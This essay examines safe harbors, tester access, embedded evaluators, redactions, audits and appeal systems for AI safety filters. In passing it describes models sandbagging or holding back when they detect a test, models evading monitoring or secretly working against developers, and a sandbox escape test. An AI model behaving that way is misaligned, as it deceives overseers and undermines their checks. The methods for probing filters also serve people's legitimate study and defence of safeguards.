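Under HackerOne's guidance on the scheme, a company also cannot withdraw the safe harbor from past work just because it later disagrees with the researcher, and it cannot decide alone that someone acted in bad faith. Both sides should try to agree and, if they can't, look to established practice in security research.

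New programs on HackerOne automatically get its older safe harbor for ordinary software, but companies must opt in to the AI version. Opting in does not change which systems a company invites people to test, so a program that covers only the company's website still excludes its chatbot.

It is unclear whether any leading AI developer has adopted the scheme. HackerOne's announcement named Anthropic as a customer but did not list it as an adopter. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control of outside research and that neither company answered its questions.

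OpenAI's safe harbor, as extended in 2024, is the closest equivalent among the large developers. Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish flaws but asks to coordinate the timing. Its policy defines good-faith research as testing for the "sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability, and limits researchers to what is "minimally required" to prove that the vulnerability exists.

This rule makes sense for a software flaw, which one demonstration can usually prove, but it works badly for measuring a filter. A single harmful answer proves that misses can happen, but the researcher in the earlier example needs about 246 requests to estimate how often they do. A researcher looking for false positives may send only harmless requests and find no vulnerability.

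### Impostors, other companies and good faith

The available protections cover different risks:

| Protection | Criminal charges | Lawsuit by the developer | Account ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK testing defense, once regulations exist | Protects authorized testers from the listed offenses | No protection | No protection |
| US Justice Department policy of 2022 | Discourages federal hacking charges over good-faith security research | No protection | No protection |
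| HackerOne's AI safe harbor | May help against hacking charges | Protects testers | No explicit promise |
| Technical safe harbor proposed in 2024 | No protection | No protection | Protects testers |

Critics of safe harbors worry that attackers will pose as researchers. A promise not to sue would help an impostor very little, because most people who misuse a chatbot never face a lawsuit, and the promise would not apply to someone acting in bad faith. An account protected from suspension would help more, because an attacker could use it to probe the filter hundreds of times.

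The company can reduce this risk without banning testing. It could ask researchers to register what they will test and roughly how many requests they will send, then compare the plan with its logs. The company would have good reason to step in if someone registered a study with 250 requests on many subjects and then sent 20,000 about one toxin. The filter would stay active on registered accounts, so registration would not entitle anyone to a dangerous answer.

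For child abuse images, a later check is not enough, since an impostor may want only the image and would have it after the first successful request. Pfefferkorn suggests limiting legal immunity to people who work for a particular company or have a contract with it. This would make impostors easier to exclude, because the company would know who its testers are, but it would also exclude independent researchers the company does not want to hire. Under the British plan, the government chooses the testers, so a charity could examine a model without working for the developer. The charity would still need access to the model, and ministers would have to process applications quickly enough for the results to matter.

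A private promise also binds only the company that makes it. Suppose a travel company has adopted HackerOne's safe harbor, but the AI developer whose model runs its chatbot has not. The developer can still block a researcher who tests the chatbot or bring its own claim against them. HackerOne's promise of support may help in a lawsuit, but it is weaker than a promise to pay the researcher's legal costs.

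US hacking law punishes access without authorization, so a company's clear statement that the researcher had permission makes prosecution much harder. But possessing an abuse image is a crime regardless of a company's permission, so a developer's safe harbor cannot make it legal to test a filter with one.

The Justice Department's 2022 policy has a similar gap. Prosecutors said they would not charge people under the hacking law for good-faith security research, but Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal officer, told CyberScoop that the policy does not necessarily apply to all AI research. Someone testing whether a chatbot gives biased medical advice, for example, is not obviously looking for a security flaw.

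It is still hard to decide who acted in good faith. A company has a conflict of interest when the research makes it look bad, and the researcher has one too. HackerOne's rule that neither side decides alone improves on the sole discretion that Meta and Anthropic claimed in 2024. But HackerOne did not create a tribunal, so a serious disagreement could still end in court, where the company can usually afford a longer case.

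An independent panel could settle such disputes faster. It could assess good faith largely from a researcher's conduct, without guessing at motives, by checking whether they reported the flaw promptly, stored harmful answers securely, respected other users' privacy and sent no more requests than the study needed. The panel would need a statistician as well as a lawyer to judge the number of requests, because someone who thinks one attempt is enough might see 246 as abuse.

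## What access outside testers are given

A safe harbor protects researchers from a lawsuit or a ban, but it doesn't let them see more of the filter than other users do. They send a request and get an answer or a refusal. Many of a filter's faults don't show up in those responses, so developers give a few chosen testers more access, such as to the classifier's scores, versions of the model without some protections, or internal documents.

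### What each kind of access can reveal

| Access | Filter failures it can reveal | Failures that stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | False positives and misses among the requests the tester sends | Which layer failed, and how much real misuse gets through |
| Classifier scores | Blocks that only just succeeded, and misses that scored as clearly harmless | Kinds of misuse the tester did not think to try |
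| Versions with protections removed | Layers with the same blind spots, and how much harm a miss could do | Whether the protections are running for every user |
| Written reasoning | Dangers the model failed to recognize, and refusals for bad reasons | Anything the model leaves out of its reasoning |
| Internal documents and records | Gaps in coverage, and faults the company has not made public | Faults that nobody recorded |
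| Conversations with staff | Faults that staff know about but have not written down | Faults that nobody has noticed |

Suppose a tester sends 200 harmful requests to a filter that blocks everything scoring 0.50 or higher. The filter blocks 180, so its recall on this test is 90%. A tester who can see the scores might notice that 60 of the 180 scored below 0.55. If the developer raised the threshold to 0.55 to reduce false positives, recall on the same requests would fall to 60%. The scores also help explain the 20 misses. A slightly lower threshold would catch a request that scored 0.48, but the classifier does not recognize the kind of request that scored 0.02, and the developer will probably have to retrain the classifier to catch it.

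Testers can find out which layer failed by removing the layers one at a time. Suppose a completely unprotected model gives harmful answers to all of 1,000 requests, and the testers then try the same requests on better protected versions:

| Version tested | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| No protection | 1,000 |
| Refusal training only | 100 |
| Classifiers only | 100 |
| Refusal training and classifiers | 40 |

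If the two layers failed independently, only 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10 requests would get past both. Instead 40 do, so when one layer misses a request, the other is more likely to miss it too. Someone with an ordinary account sees only the 40. They cannot tell whether one layer is doing all the blocking, or predict that 100 harmful answers would get through if the classifiers stopped running.

A tester who can read a model's raw reasoning can check whether the model answered a harmful question because it overlooked the danger, or noticed the danger and answered anyway. The developer would need to correct these faults differently. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave such access to METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of advanced AI, for a pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. This access may become less useful as models get better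 at solving problems without writing out their reasoning.

Records can reveal failures that no test of the model would find, such as the 11 months in which Anthropic's biology classifiers were inactive on contractors' chats. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's report of the same name, notes that Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier and that, after disclosing the gap, the company revised an earlier risk rating for the worse.

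OpenAI has supported outside tests of early model versions since GPT-4, but until recently outsiders often tested only the final version, shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argues that such tests could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. A company's staff may use a model for months before the public does. Whether monitoring covers that use depends on the company's procedures, which a tester cannot examine by questioning the finished model.

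### Why capability tests need a helpful-only model

When a model refuses a question, a tester does not learn whether it could have answered. If the model would answer a share c of the questions correctly without refusals, and it refuses a share r of them regardless of difficulty, then

test score = c × (1 − r)

A model that can answer 10% of the questions and refuses 30% of them will score 7%, the same as a model that can answer 70% and refuses 90%. The second model needs a much stronger filter, because an attacker who overcomes its refusals can get far more correct answers from it.

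In the UK AI Security Institute's sandbox test of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model refused to try to escape in most runs. Counting those refusals as failed attempts would have put its measured ability at about a third of what it showed when it tried.

Leaving out the refused questions does not fully solve the problem. Models tend to refuse the most dangerous questions, so the ones they answer are milder than the test as a whole. This is another case of selective labels, in which the filter determines which outcomes the tester can observe. A model may also give a deliberately vague answer, which a tester could mistake for ignorance.

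A helpful-only model, which has had no refusal training, removes most of these obstacles. Testers can use it to measure what information the model can provide, and then judge how much harm would result from a harmful answer the safeguards missed. They can also use it to test an output classifier, because a model that refuses almost every harmful request produces too few harmful answers for testers to tell how many the classifier would catch.

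Tests on a helpful-only model can still underestimate a danger. The model may hold back when it detects a test, or the testers may not know how best to use it. These tests also don't show whether the public version's filter works. Developers have good reason to be careful about who gets a helpful-only model, because it can give users the answers the filter is meant to block.

### What Anthropic gave two government institutes

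In 2025 Anthropic gave the US government's CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute most of these kinds of access for testing its classifiers. Both tested versions of the classifiers for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release, and continued to test later versions.

The institutes received models with every level of protection, from none to full. They could start with an unprotected version and move on to better-protected ones, so they knew at each step whether the model or the filter had caused an attempt to fail. Anthropic also supplied helpful-only versions, which let the institutes judge more precisely how harmful an answer was.

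The documents included the weaknesses the company already knew about and the specific requests the filter should block. The testers could therefore avoid rediscovering known faults and concentrate on the parts of the filter where a new one would matter most. Anthropic wrote that without the documents, the testers would have been "searching blindly".

The live classifier scores showed the testers whether each failed attempt had come closer than the last. During critical periods, the institutes and Anthropic's engineers were in contact every day.

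The institutes found a range of weaknesses, some before release and some after. Anthropic fixed several of them individually. The discovery of one technique led it to restructure the safeguards, because blocking only that technique would have left related ones usable. An outsider who could report only a single bad answer would have been less likely to prompt such a large change.

Anthropic concludes that deeper access let the testers find more sophisticated flaws. This is plausible, but the company did not publish how long the work took or compare the testers with a team that had less access. The number of flaws also can't be used to estimate the risk from real attackers, who do not see the scores or the documents and might need far longer to find the same flaws. This difference helps the developer, who can fix a weakness before attackers find it.

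### Evaluators who work inside the companies

After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to bring outside evaluators into their offices. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving such a team "employee-like access". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six people from METR had begun to receive this access. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to METR's reports but cannot veto them. It also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but evaluators other than METR get less access and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic was in early discussions with Hugging Face as well. A few months earlier, commercial filters had obstructed Hugging Face's own investigation.

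OpenAI took a different approach. On November 16, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it announced agreements with four organizations, each with a defined subject:

| Organization | What it will assess | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
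| METR | Misbehavior during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks, starting in early December |
| Goodfire, an interpretability company | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

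Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff can read the raw reasoning of a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They may not publish results about internal-only models, so if such a model evaded monitoring, the public would not learn of it from Transluce's report. OpenAI can also redact confidential information and ask Transluce to delay publication.

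Transluce's agreement also has safeguards against its work being quietly narrowed. Transluce may ask for more access at any time, and it will publicly report what it requested and what OpenAI refused. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report. This matters for correcting faults because the committee can question OpenAI's management about evidence the public never sees.

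Apollo's staff may talk to OpenAI employees, but they need OpenAI's formal confirmation before publishing what those employees tell them, unless they can establish it independently. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week. If OpenAI refuses to confirm this and Apollo finds no record of it, Apollo can disclose the refusal but not the engineer's account. The rule keeps rumors and misunderstandings out of the report, but it also gives OpenAI some control over whether Apollo can publish faults that only OpenAI's staff know about.

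*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (NPR, 2026) reports criticism that these terms fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee who wants to report a fault discreetly therefore has little reason to approach the evaluators.

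OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that the industry has no standards yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Transluce agrees with the critics about the label, writing that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. It plans a fuller assessment in early 2027.

The limits may already be affecting the results. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on December 4 that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Researchers at Nightingale said Apollo might be unable to reach a definite conclusion. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had called the right to explain such limits publicly an essential part of the agreement. If Apollo couldn't explain them, readers might take an inconclusive report as reassurance.

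OpenAI's four assessments concern how models behave in training and inside the company, not what ordinary users get past its biology and cyber filters. Even if all four succeed, the filters' recall on real traffic could remain unknown.

### What METR could tell the public

METR's reports on Anthropic in October and November 2026 show how much evidence reaches the public when an evaluator has seen confidential material.

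The October review concerned the risk that Anthropic's own models would misbehave in important work. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to safeguards. They had read the internal version of the company's risk report, which contained examples missing from the public one. Those examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

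The public learned from this review that the published evidence was too favorable, but not by how much. Readers could not see the examples, so they could not judge whether the monitor had missed a few unusual cases or something common. But if METR had received only the public version, readers would not have known about the difference.

The review came from an older agreement that allowed Anthropic to veto it or cut any part. The company redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues say the publication review led to minor changes but did not alter their conclusions.

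In November, METR published a much larger study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The study is a good test of what evaluators with deep access can publish, though it has nothing to do with a safety filter. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It was very uncertain and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

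Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and list which important evidence it could and could not discuss. But METR said some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

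Anthropic therefore cut nothing from the October report, which it could have vetoed, and a great deal from the November report, which was based on much deeper access. The October reviewers had read one document and written a fairly brief assessment, while the November team had spent weeks with internal data that competitors would like to have. The number of redactions is a poor measure of a company's openness, because an evaluator who sees only harmless material will write nothing the company needs to redact.

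METR also compared the private and public versions of Anthropic's risk report. In the public version, released in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this more likely too high than too low, but it called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models in use in mid-July posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

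The public statement may have been accurate, but it left out doubts that mattered to anyone watching for a value of two. A developer could do the same with a filter by publishing the recall figure from its best test and omitting a lower one. Only someone who can read the internal results is likely to notice the omission.

Redactions need not damage a report about a filter as much. Suppose evaluators find that 30 of 200 harmful requests got through. The requests and answers may be too dangerous to publish, but the evaluators can safely publish the 15% miss rate and give the developer the 30 examples to repair the filter. This works only if the agreement protects the numbers from redaction. In METR's November report, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which could include an embarrassing count as well as a dangerous answer.

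An evaluator can also check the redactions. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), Anthropic gave METR the complete risk report, and METR assessed what the company had removed from the public version. Readers still couldn't see the removed passages, but they had an outside opinion on whether the cuts were reasonable.

### European rules and a proposal for audits

All these arrangements depend on what each company chooses to offer. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets a common minimum for companies that sign it. Signing is voluntary but gives a company a way to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act.

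The code asks companies to have qualified outsiders, in addition to their own staff, test the most capable models before release. A company can skip the outside testing if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and found none.

After releasing a model, companies should give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, including its written reasoning. Evaluators should also get the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model if one exists. Companies may not retaliate against evaluators, legally or technically, for testing responsibly and publishing the results, and normally may not delay publication by more than 30 business days.

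These terms would help an outsider learn what a model can do and which harmful requests get past its filter. But the list of what evaluators should get after release omits classifier scores, stored conversations and interviews with staff, so an evaluator given everything on it still could not measure the filter's recall on real traffic. Companies also publish their own criteria for choosing evaluators, and the word "adequate" allows them to choose very few.

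*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more demanding system, closer to financial auditing. Auditors would examine the whole organization, including its internal use of AI, its security and how it makes safety decisions. The more confidence they were supposed to provide, the more access they would have to records, training processes and staff.

The proposal, published in January, defines four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best practice at the time, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. At the second level, which Brundage and colleagues recommend as a near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more non-public information and rely less on the company's claims. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company,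 but nobody yet knows how to do this in practice.

The difference between the levels matters for a fault like Anthropic's inactive biology classifiers. An auditor who accepts a company's description of where its filter runs could test the filter thoroughly and approve it without learning that it does not cover some chats. Checking the description against the company's systems gives the auditor a chance of finding those chats. Anthropic had not noticed the gap either, so this example involves no dishonesty.

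Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse automatically when their assumptions stop being true. A safety filter can change completely within weeks, as Fable 5's biology filter did in the summer of 2026. Under the proposal, such a change could trigger a new review, and automatic checks could run between the main audits.

Under the proposal, the public would get a summary or a redacted report, while company boards and sometimes regulators would get the full text. If material is too sensitive to share directly, a few auditors could read it on the company's premises, or an AI system could summarize it. Summarizing users' conversations would protect their privacy, but an AI system that shared the filter's blind spots might leave out the misses the auditors were looking for.

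### Leaks, cost and dependence

Each additional person with access is another possible source of a leak. A stolen login to a helpful-only model would give the thief an unfiltered model, and stolen classifier scores could help an attacker improve failed attempts. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and used up a substantial amount of credits on public models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes the attackers accessed no sensitive information in either incident, but it called both near-misses and increased its spending on security.

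Developers can reduce this risk without withholding everything. OpenAI will provide the devices that Transluce's staff use on its premises, and it approves each person in advance. Not all evaluators need the same access. Someone measuring false positives can use a fully protected model and harmless requests, while developers can limit a helpful-only model to a few teams with strong security. Reviewers need security clearances to examine filters built on government secrets.

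Deep access also takes a lot of work. METR's November study took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks and included about 15 interviews. If Apollo's six people work full time for four months, their pilot will take two person-years. METR can afford such projects because it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, but few other nonprofits in the field are likely to have that much.

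Finding weaknesses in a filter is some of the most useful work outside testers do, and it takes far less time than measuring how often the filter fails, which can require months of reading unflagged traffic. In March, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and had found several new weaknesses. In October, METR reported similar results from three weeks at OpenAI, where a METR staff member worked with someone from Redwood Research.

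The most serious objection concerns independence. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks, but METR has no legal power over Anthropic, and the company can withdraw its access. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff, and notes that METR has disclosed that some of them have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR works from a shared research center that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

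METR accepted no payment from Anthropic for the November study, though it used free tokens, meaning free use of the company's models. METR says several companies it has worked with have provided tokens and access. It probably depends more on the access, because it could buy tokens elsewhere but can't study Anthropic's internal records without Anthropic's consent. Goodfire's position may be more awkward. Mowshowitz thinks its assessment looks much like contract work for OpenAI, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

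METR has still criticized Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its case about the risks of automated research. METR later published an updated review and expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the same lines. Some of METR's October and November findings were also unwelcome. These examples suggest that METR does not simply approve what it is shown, but they can't show whether it would be as frank if a finding threatened a major product launch, or whether companies avoid evaluators they expect to be harsher.

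Brundage and colleagues suggest ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard contracts would stop companies from shopping for an auditor with convenient terms, and a separate body would supervise auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. The group also wants to explore ways of paying auditors that avoid this dependence.

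Other researchers doubt that independent auditors would be enough. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to talk of auditing the risk of losing control of AI, because companies make few precise claims that anyone could verify and researchers have no settled way to measure the danger. If experts have to rely on judgment, Cotra wants the evidence to be public so that others can judge it too. This objection is weaker for safety filters, because evaluators who agree on the rules and can read the traffic can count the harmful answers the filter missed, even if some are too dangerous to publish.

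## How to build a filter that can be corrected

An outside evaluator may find an error in a filter, but the error remains until the evidence reaches someone who can change the filter. A developer could make the evidence more likely to reach that person by providing a notice to the user, a reporting channel outside the filter, an appeals process, a dated log of rule changes, an independent reviewer and an expiry date for every rule.

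Email systems and social media platforms already use versions of most of these parts. Much of the evidence comes from the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which gives users of online services the right to challenge decisions about their posts and accounts.

### A notice with a reason code

When the filter blocks a request or sends it to a weaker model, the user gets a notice with a short code naming the rule, its version and the layer that acted, for example "biology rule 14, version of March 1, input classifier". Without a notice, users may mistake the filter's action for a bad answer. If the notice gives no reason, they know the filter acted but not what to challenge.

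Notices give attackers some feedback, and keeping the codes accurate takes work. A classifier can report which rule it applied, but a model's own refusal may not follow any numbered rule, in which case the developer could only label it as the model's decision.

The DSA requires something similar of services that host users' content. Under the final text from the Council of the EU, a service that removes a post or suspends an account must give the user a "clear and specific" statement of reasons. The statement must include the facts behind the decision, the law or contract term the service relied on, any use of automation, and the ways to appeal.

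The duty to give reasons probably doesn't cover a chatbot's refusal. It applies to hosting services, and the European Commission brought ChatGPT under the law's strictest tier in August 2026 as a search engine (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Even if ChatGPT also counts as a host for the conversations it stores, a refused answer is not obviously a restriction on something the user posted.

### A reporting channel outside the filter

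Users also need a way to report a dangerous answer without the filter blocking the report for quoting it. A button next to each answer could send the developer a conversation identifier, and the system would copy the exchange into restricted storage. The developer would have to protect that storage and pay trained staff to read unpleasant and sometimes dangerous material.

Email operators have had this problem for years, because complaints about spam usually include the spam and can set off a spam filter. Ramasubramanian (2007), in *Best practices for abuse@ mailbox and network abuse complaint handling?*, quotes Niels Bakker making this point on a mailing list for network operators. The industry body M3AAWG recommends that addresses for abuse complaints support "unfiltered reception" of reports in the Abuse Reporting Format. Falk and Kucherawy (2012), in *Creation and Use of Email Feedback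 Reports*, describe this format as machine-readable, so a mail system can recognize a report by its structure without evaluating the spam inside.

Many networks have not followed this recommendation. Hess (2016) wrote in *Should abuse mailboxes have quotas?* that many apply their standard spam and virus checks to abuse addresses. A sender whose server is on a blocklist may be unable to report anything to them.

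Mail servers consult shared blocklists when deciding what to reject. *Overview of Best Email DNS-Based List (DNSBL) Operational Practices* (Lewis and Sergeant, 2012) says that the operator of such a list must not use it in a way that blocks requests for removal from it. If the address that receives these requests gets too much spam to go unfiltered, the operator should use a filter with as few false positives as practical. The document is guidance, not a binding standard, but its principle also suits AI filters, where the classifier that blocked a request should not decide whether a complaint about the block gets through.

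### An appeal to someone else

The person who decides an appeal should not have made the original decision or written the rule. If the developer reruns the same classifier, it will probably repeat its mistake. Reviewing an appeal well takes time and expertise, since a generalist may not know whether a question about venom is ordinary pharmacology.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), platforms must let users complain for free for at least six months after a decision. Qualified staff must supervise how complaints are decided, and the process can't be fully automated. Users can also go to a certified out-of-court dispute body, whose decisions are not binding. People who reported a post that the platform left up have the same rights, so the system covers misses as well as false positives.

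Platforms can meet such a duty with an almost useless form. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that people appealing on Facebook and Instagram could not explain their reasons or attach evidence. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) reports that Meta will add a text box and accept up to three files. Users will also be able to reach Meta's form for reporting illegal content in two clicks, down from between 11 and 20.

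These commitments became binding on November 30, 2026, and Meta has four months to carry them out, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, considers the changes superficial because they do not solve problems such as unjustified account suspensions.

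### A dated log of rule changes

The developer should record the date of each rule change, the old and new wording, the reason and who approved it. A reviewer can then look up the rule behind an old block and check whether complaints rose after a change. Keeping the log takes little work, but a detailed public version could point attackers to recent repairs. Lewis and Sergeant recommend a public audit trail for blocklists that can leave out anything useful to spammers, such as the location of the addresses operators set up to trap them.

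The European Commission has run a public database of individual moderation decisions under the DSA since September 2023. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collected 630 million statements of reasons that eight platforms submitted to it for the second half of 2025. The entries don't contain the posts or link to them, so outsiders can count decisions but cannot check whether they were right.

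Trujillo and colleagues also found that X submitted almost nothing for the first 56 days of the period and that TikTok submitted nothing on 36 days. X's median delay was about 31 days. An AI developer could avoid similar gaps in its log of rules by making the filter load only rules that already have an entry.

### A reviewer whose findings the owner cannot suppress

An independent reviewer would see the appeals, the reports and a random sample of unflagged traffic. The developer could remove dangerous text from the reviewer's publications but not the number of errors. This protects against a company hiding a fault it knows about. Anthropic's agreement with METR for the November study did not guarantee that numbers could be published.

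Even if a company can't suppress an outside reviewer's findings, it can prevent them by withholding the evidence. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the EU's dispute bodies, made roughly 10,300 decisions from April 2025 to March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). In 72% of them, the platform did not provide the content, and the body ruled for the user by default. It received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspended accounts but could review the content in fewer than 150. Platforms sometimes said they could not find the content.

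Ruling for the user by default when a developer can't explain a block would be dangerous for some AI filters. A developer should not release an answer about a toxin just because it lost the file on that block. The reviewer could instead publish the number of blocks the developer failed to explain, and the developer could be barred from renewing a rule while that number is high.

Publication also doesn't force anyone to act. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* (Eder, Russo and colleagues, 2026) reports how often platforms' final handling of content matched the recommendations of User Rights, a Berlin dispute body that employs two of the paper's authors. The rate was close to 90% at TikTok but about 13% on Meta's platforms. The DSA requires platforms to publish the share of dispute bodies' decisions they carry out, so the public can at least see how often a company ignores them.

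### An expiry date for every rule

Developers often set broad rules at launch because they don't yet know where the danger lies. If each rule expires on a fixed date, a developer who wants to keep it has to renew it and explain what appeals and known misses have shown since. Without an expiry date, a temporary precaution can become permanent because nobody is responsible for reconsidering it.

Lewis and Sergeant say blocklist entries should generally expire unless the reason for them still exists. They report that some automated lists make more errors the longer it has been since the last sign of abuse. They recommend short lifetimes for entries where an automatic system would quickly catch renewed abuse, and accept very long ones for proven bad actors.

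A necessary rule could lapse because someone missed a deadline, so for rules against severe harms, the developer should choose a replacement in advance, such as the narrower rule that applied before. Exemptions also need expiry dates, after which the filter becomes stricter, because an outdated exemption lets harmful content through.

### Two errors from discovery to repair

Suppose that on March 1 a developer widens biology rule 14 from "making or extracting toxins" to "toxins" and adds an exemption for laboratory safety advice. Both changes expire on June 1.

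Suppose a pharmacology student asks how snake venom led to the drug captopril, and the filter blocks the question. The notice names the rule that triggered the block, and the student appeals. A biologist who didn't help write the rule reads the stored request, sees that it asks about textbook pharmacology, and allows an answer.

The biologist notices that the classifier applied the rule correctly, so retraining it would not help. The log shows that the wording changed two days earlier, just before appeals about toxins began to rise. The developer is reluctant to narrow the rule because the filter might then miss harmful material. In April the independent reviewer publishes the results of 400 appeals under rule 14, 300 of which succeeded. The developer would have to explain that figure to renew the rule in June, so it narrows the wording to "making, extracting or delivering toxins".

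On March 5 another user asks about laboratory safety and receives usable instructions for making a poison. The filter does not act, so no notice appears. The user presses the report button, and the system stores a copy of the exchange. A staff member mistakes the answer for ordinary safety advice and closes the report. The user appeals, and a chemist recognizes the danger.

Staff use the log to trace the dangerous answer to the new exemption. They search the answers stored since March 1 and find 12 similar ones. Some managers want to keep the exemption because laboratories like it, but the reviewer has told the company that in 30 days it will publish the number of dangerous answers, 13, without their text. The company narrows the exemption before then.

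If any part were missing, at least one of these errors could survive:

| Missing part | The blocked venom question | The missed poison instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The student may not realize that a filter acted | No effect, because the filter did not act |
| Exempt channel and storage | The biologist has no record to check | The filter blocks the report for quoting the instructions |
| Appeal | The classifier's decision stands | The staff member's mistake ends the case |
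| Log | Staff retrain a classifier that was following its rule | Staff fix one answer and overlook the exemption |
| Independent reviewer | Only the developer knows that most appeals succeed | The managers can keep the exemption without public criticism |
| Expiry date | The developer can ignore the criticism indefinitely | The exemption has no end date if the managers win the argument |

The poison case depends on the user wanting to report the answer. Someone looking for a poison would not report it, so the reviewer still needs the random sample of unflagged traffic.

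### Why reversal rates are not error rates

The DSA has produced several figures on how often appeals succeed:

| Decisions reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|
| Platforms' internal appeals, first two years | 30% of 165 million |
| Closed disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok at outside bodies, first half of 2025 | 52% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, cases where it saw the content | 59% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, including default decisions | 88% |
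| User Rights, all concluded cases in 2025 | 84% |

The first two figures come from the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). None of the figures measures how often platforms make mistakes, because people choose which decisions to appeal.

Suppose a filter blocks 1,000 requests, 100 of them by mistake. Half of the people it wrongly blocked appeal, but only 5% of those it rightly blocked do. That makes 50 justified appeals and 45 unjustified ones. If reviewers decide every appeal correctly, they will reverse

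50 ÷ (50 + 45) ≈ 53%

of the decisions, although only 10% of the blocks were wrong. If both groups were equally likely to appeal, the reversal rate would be 10%. A developer could also lower its reversal rate without correcting anything, by making appeals so easy that many more people with weak cases try one.

Default decisions distort the figures further. Most of the 88% for Appeals Centre Europe comes from cases in which nobody examined the content. User Rights had the same problem. It decided 66% of its cases about restricted content on the basis that the platform had not supplied the expected material, and nearly all of those decisions favored the user.

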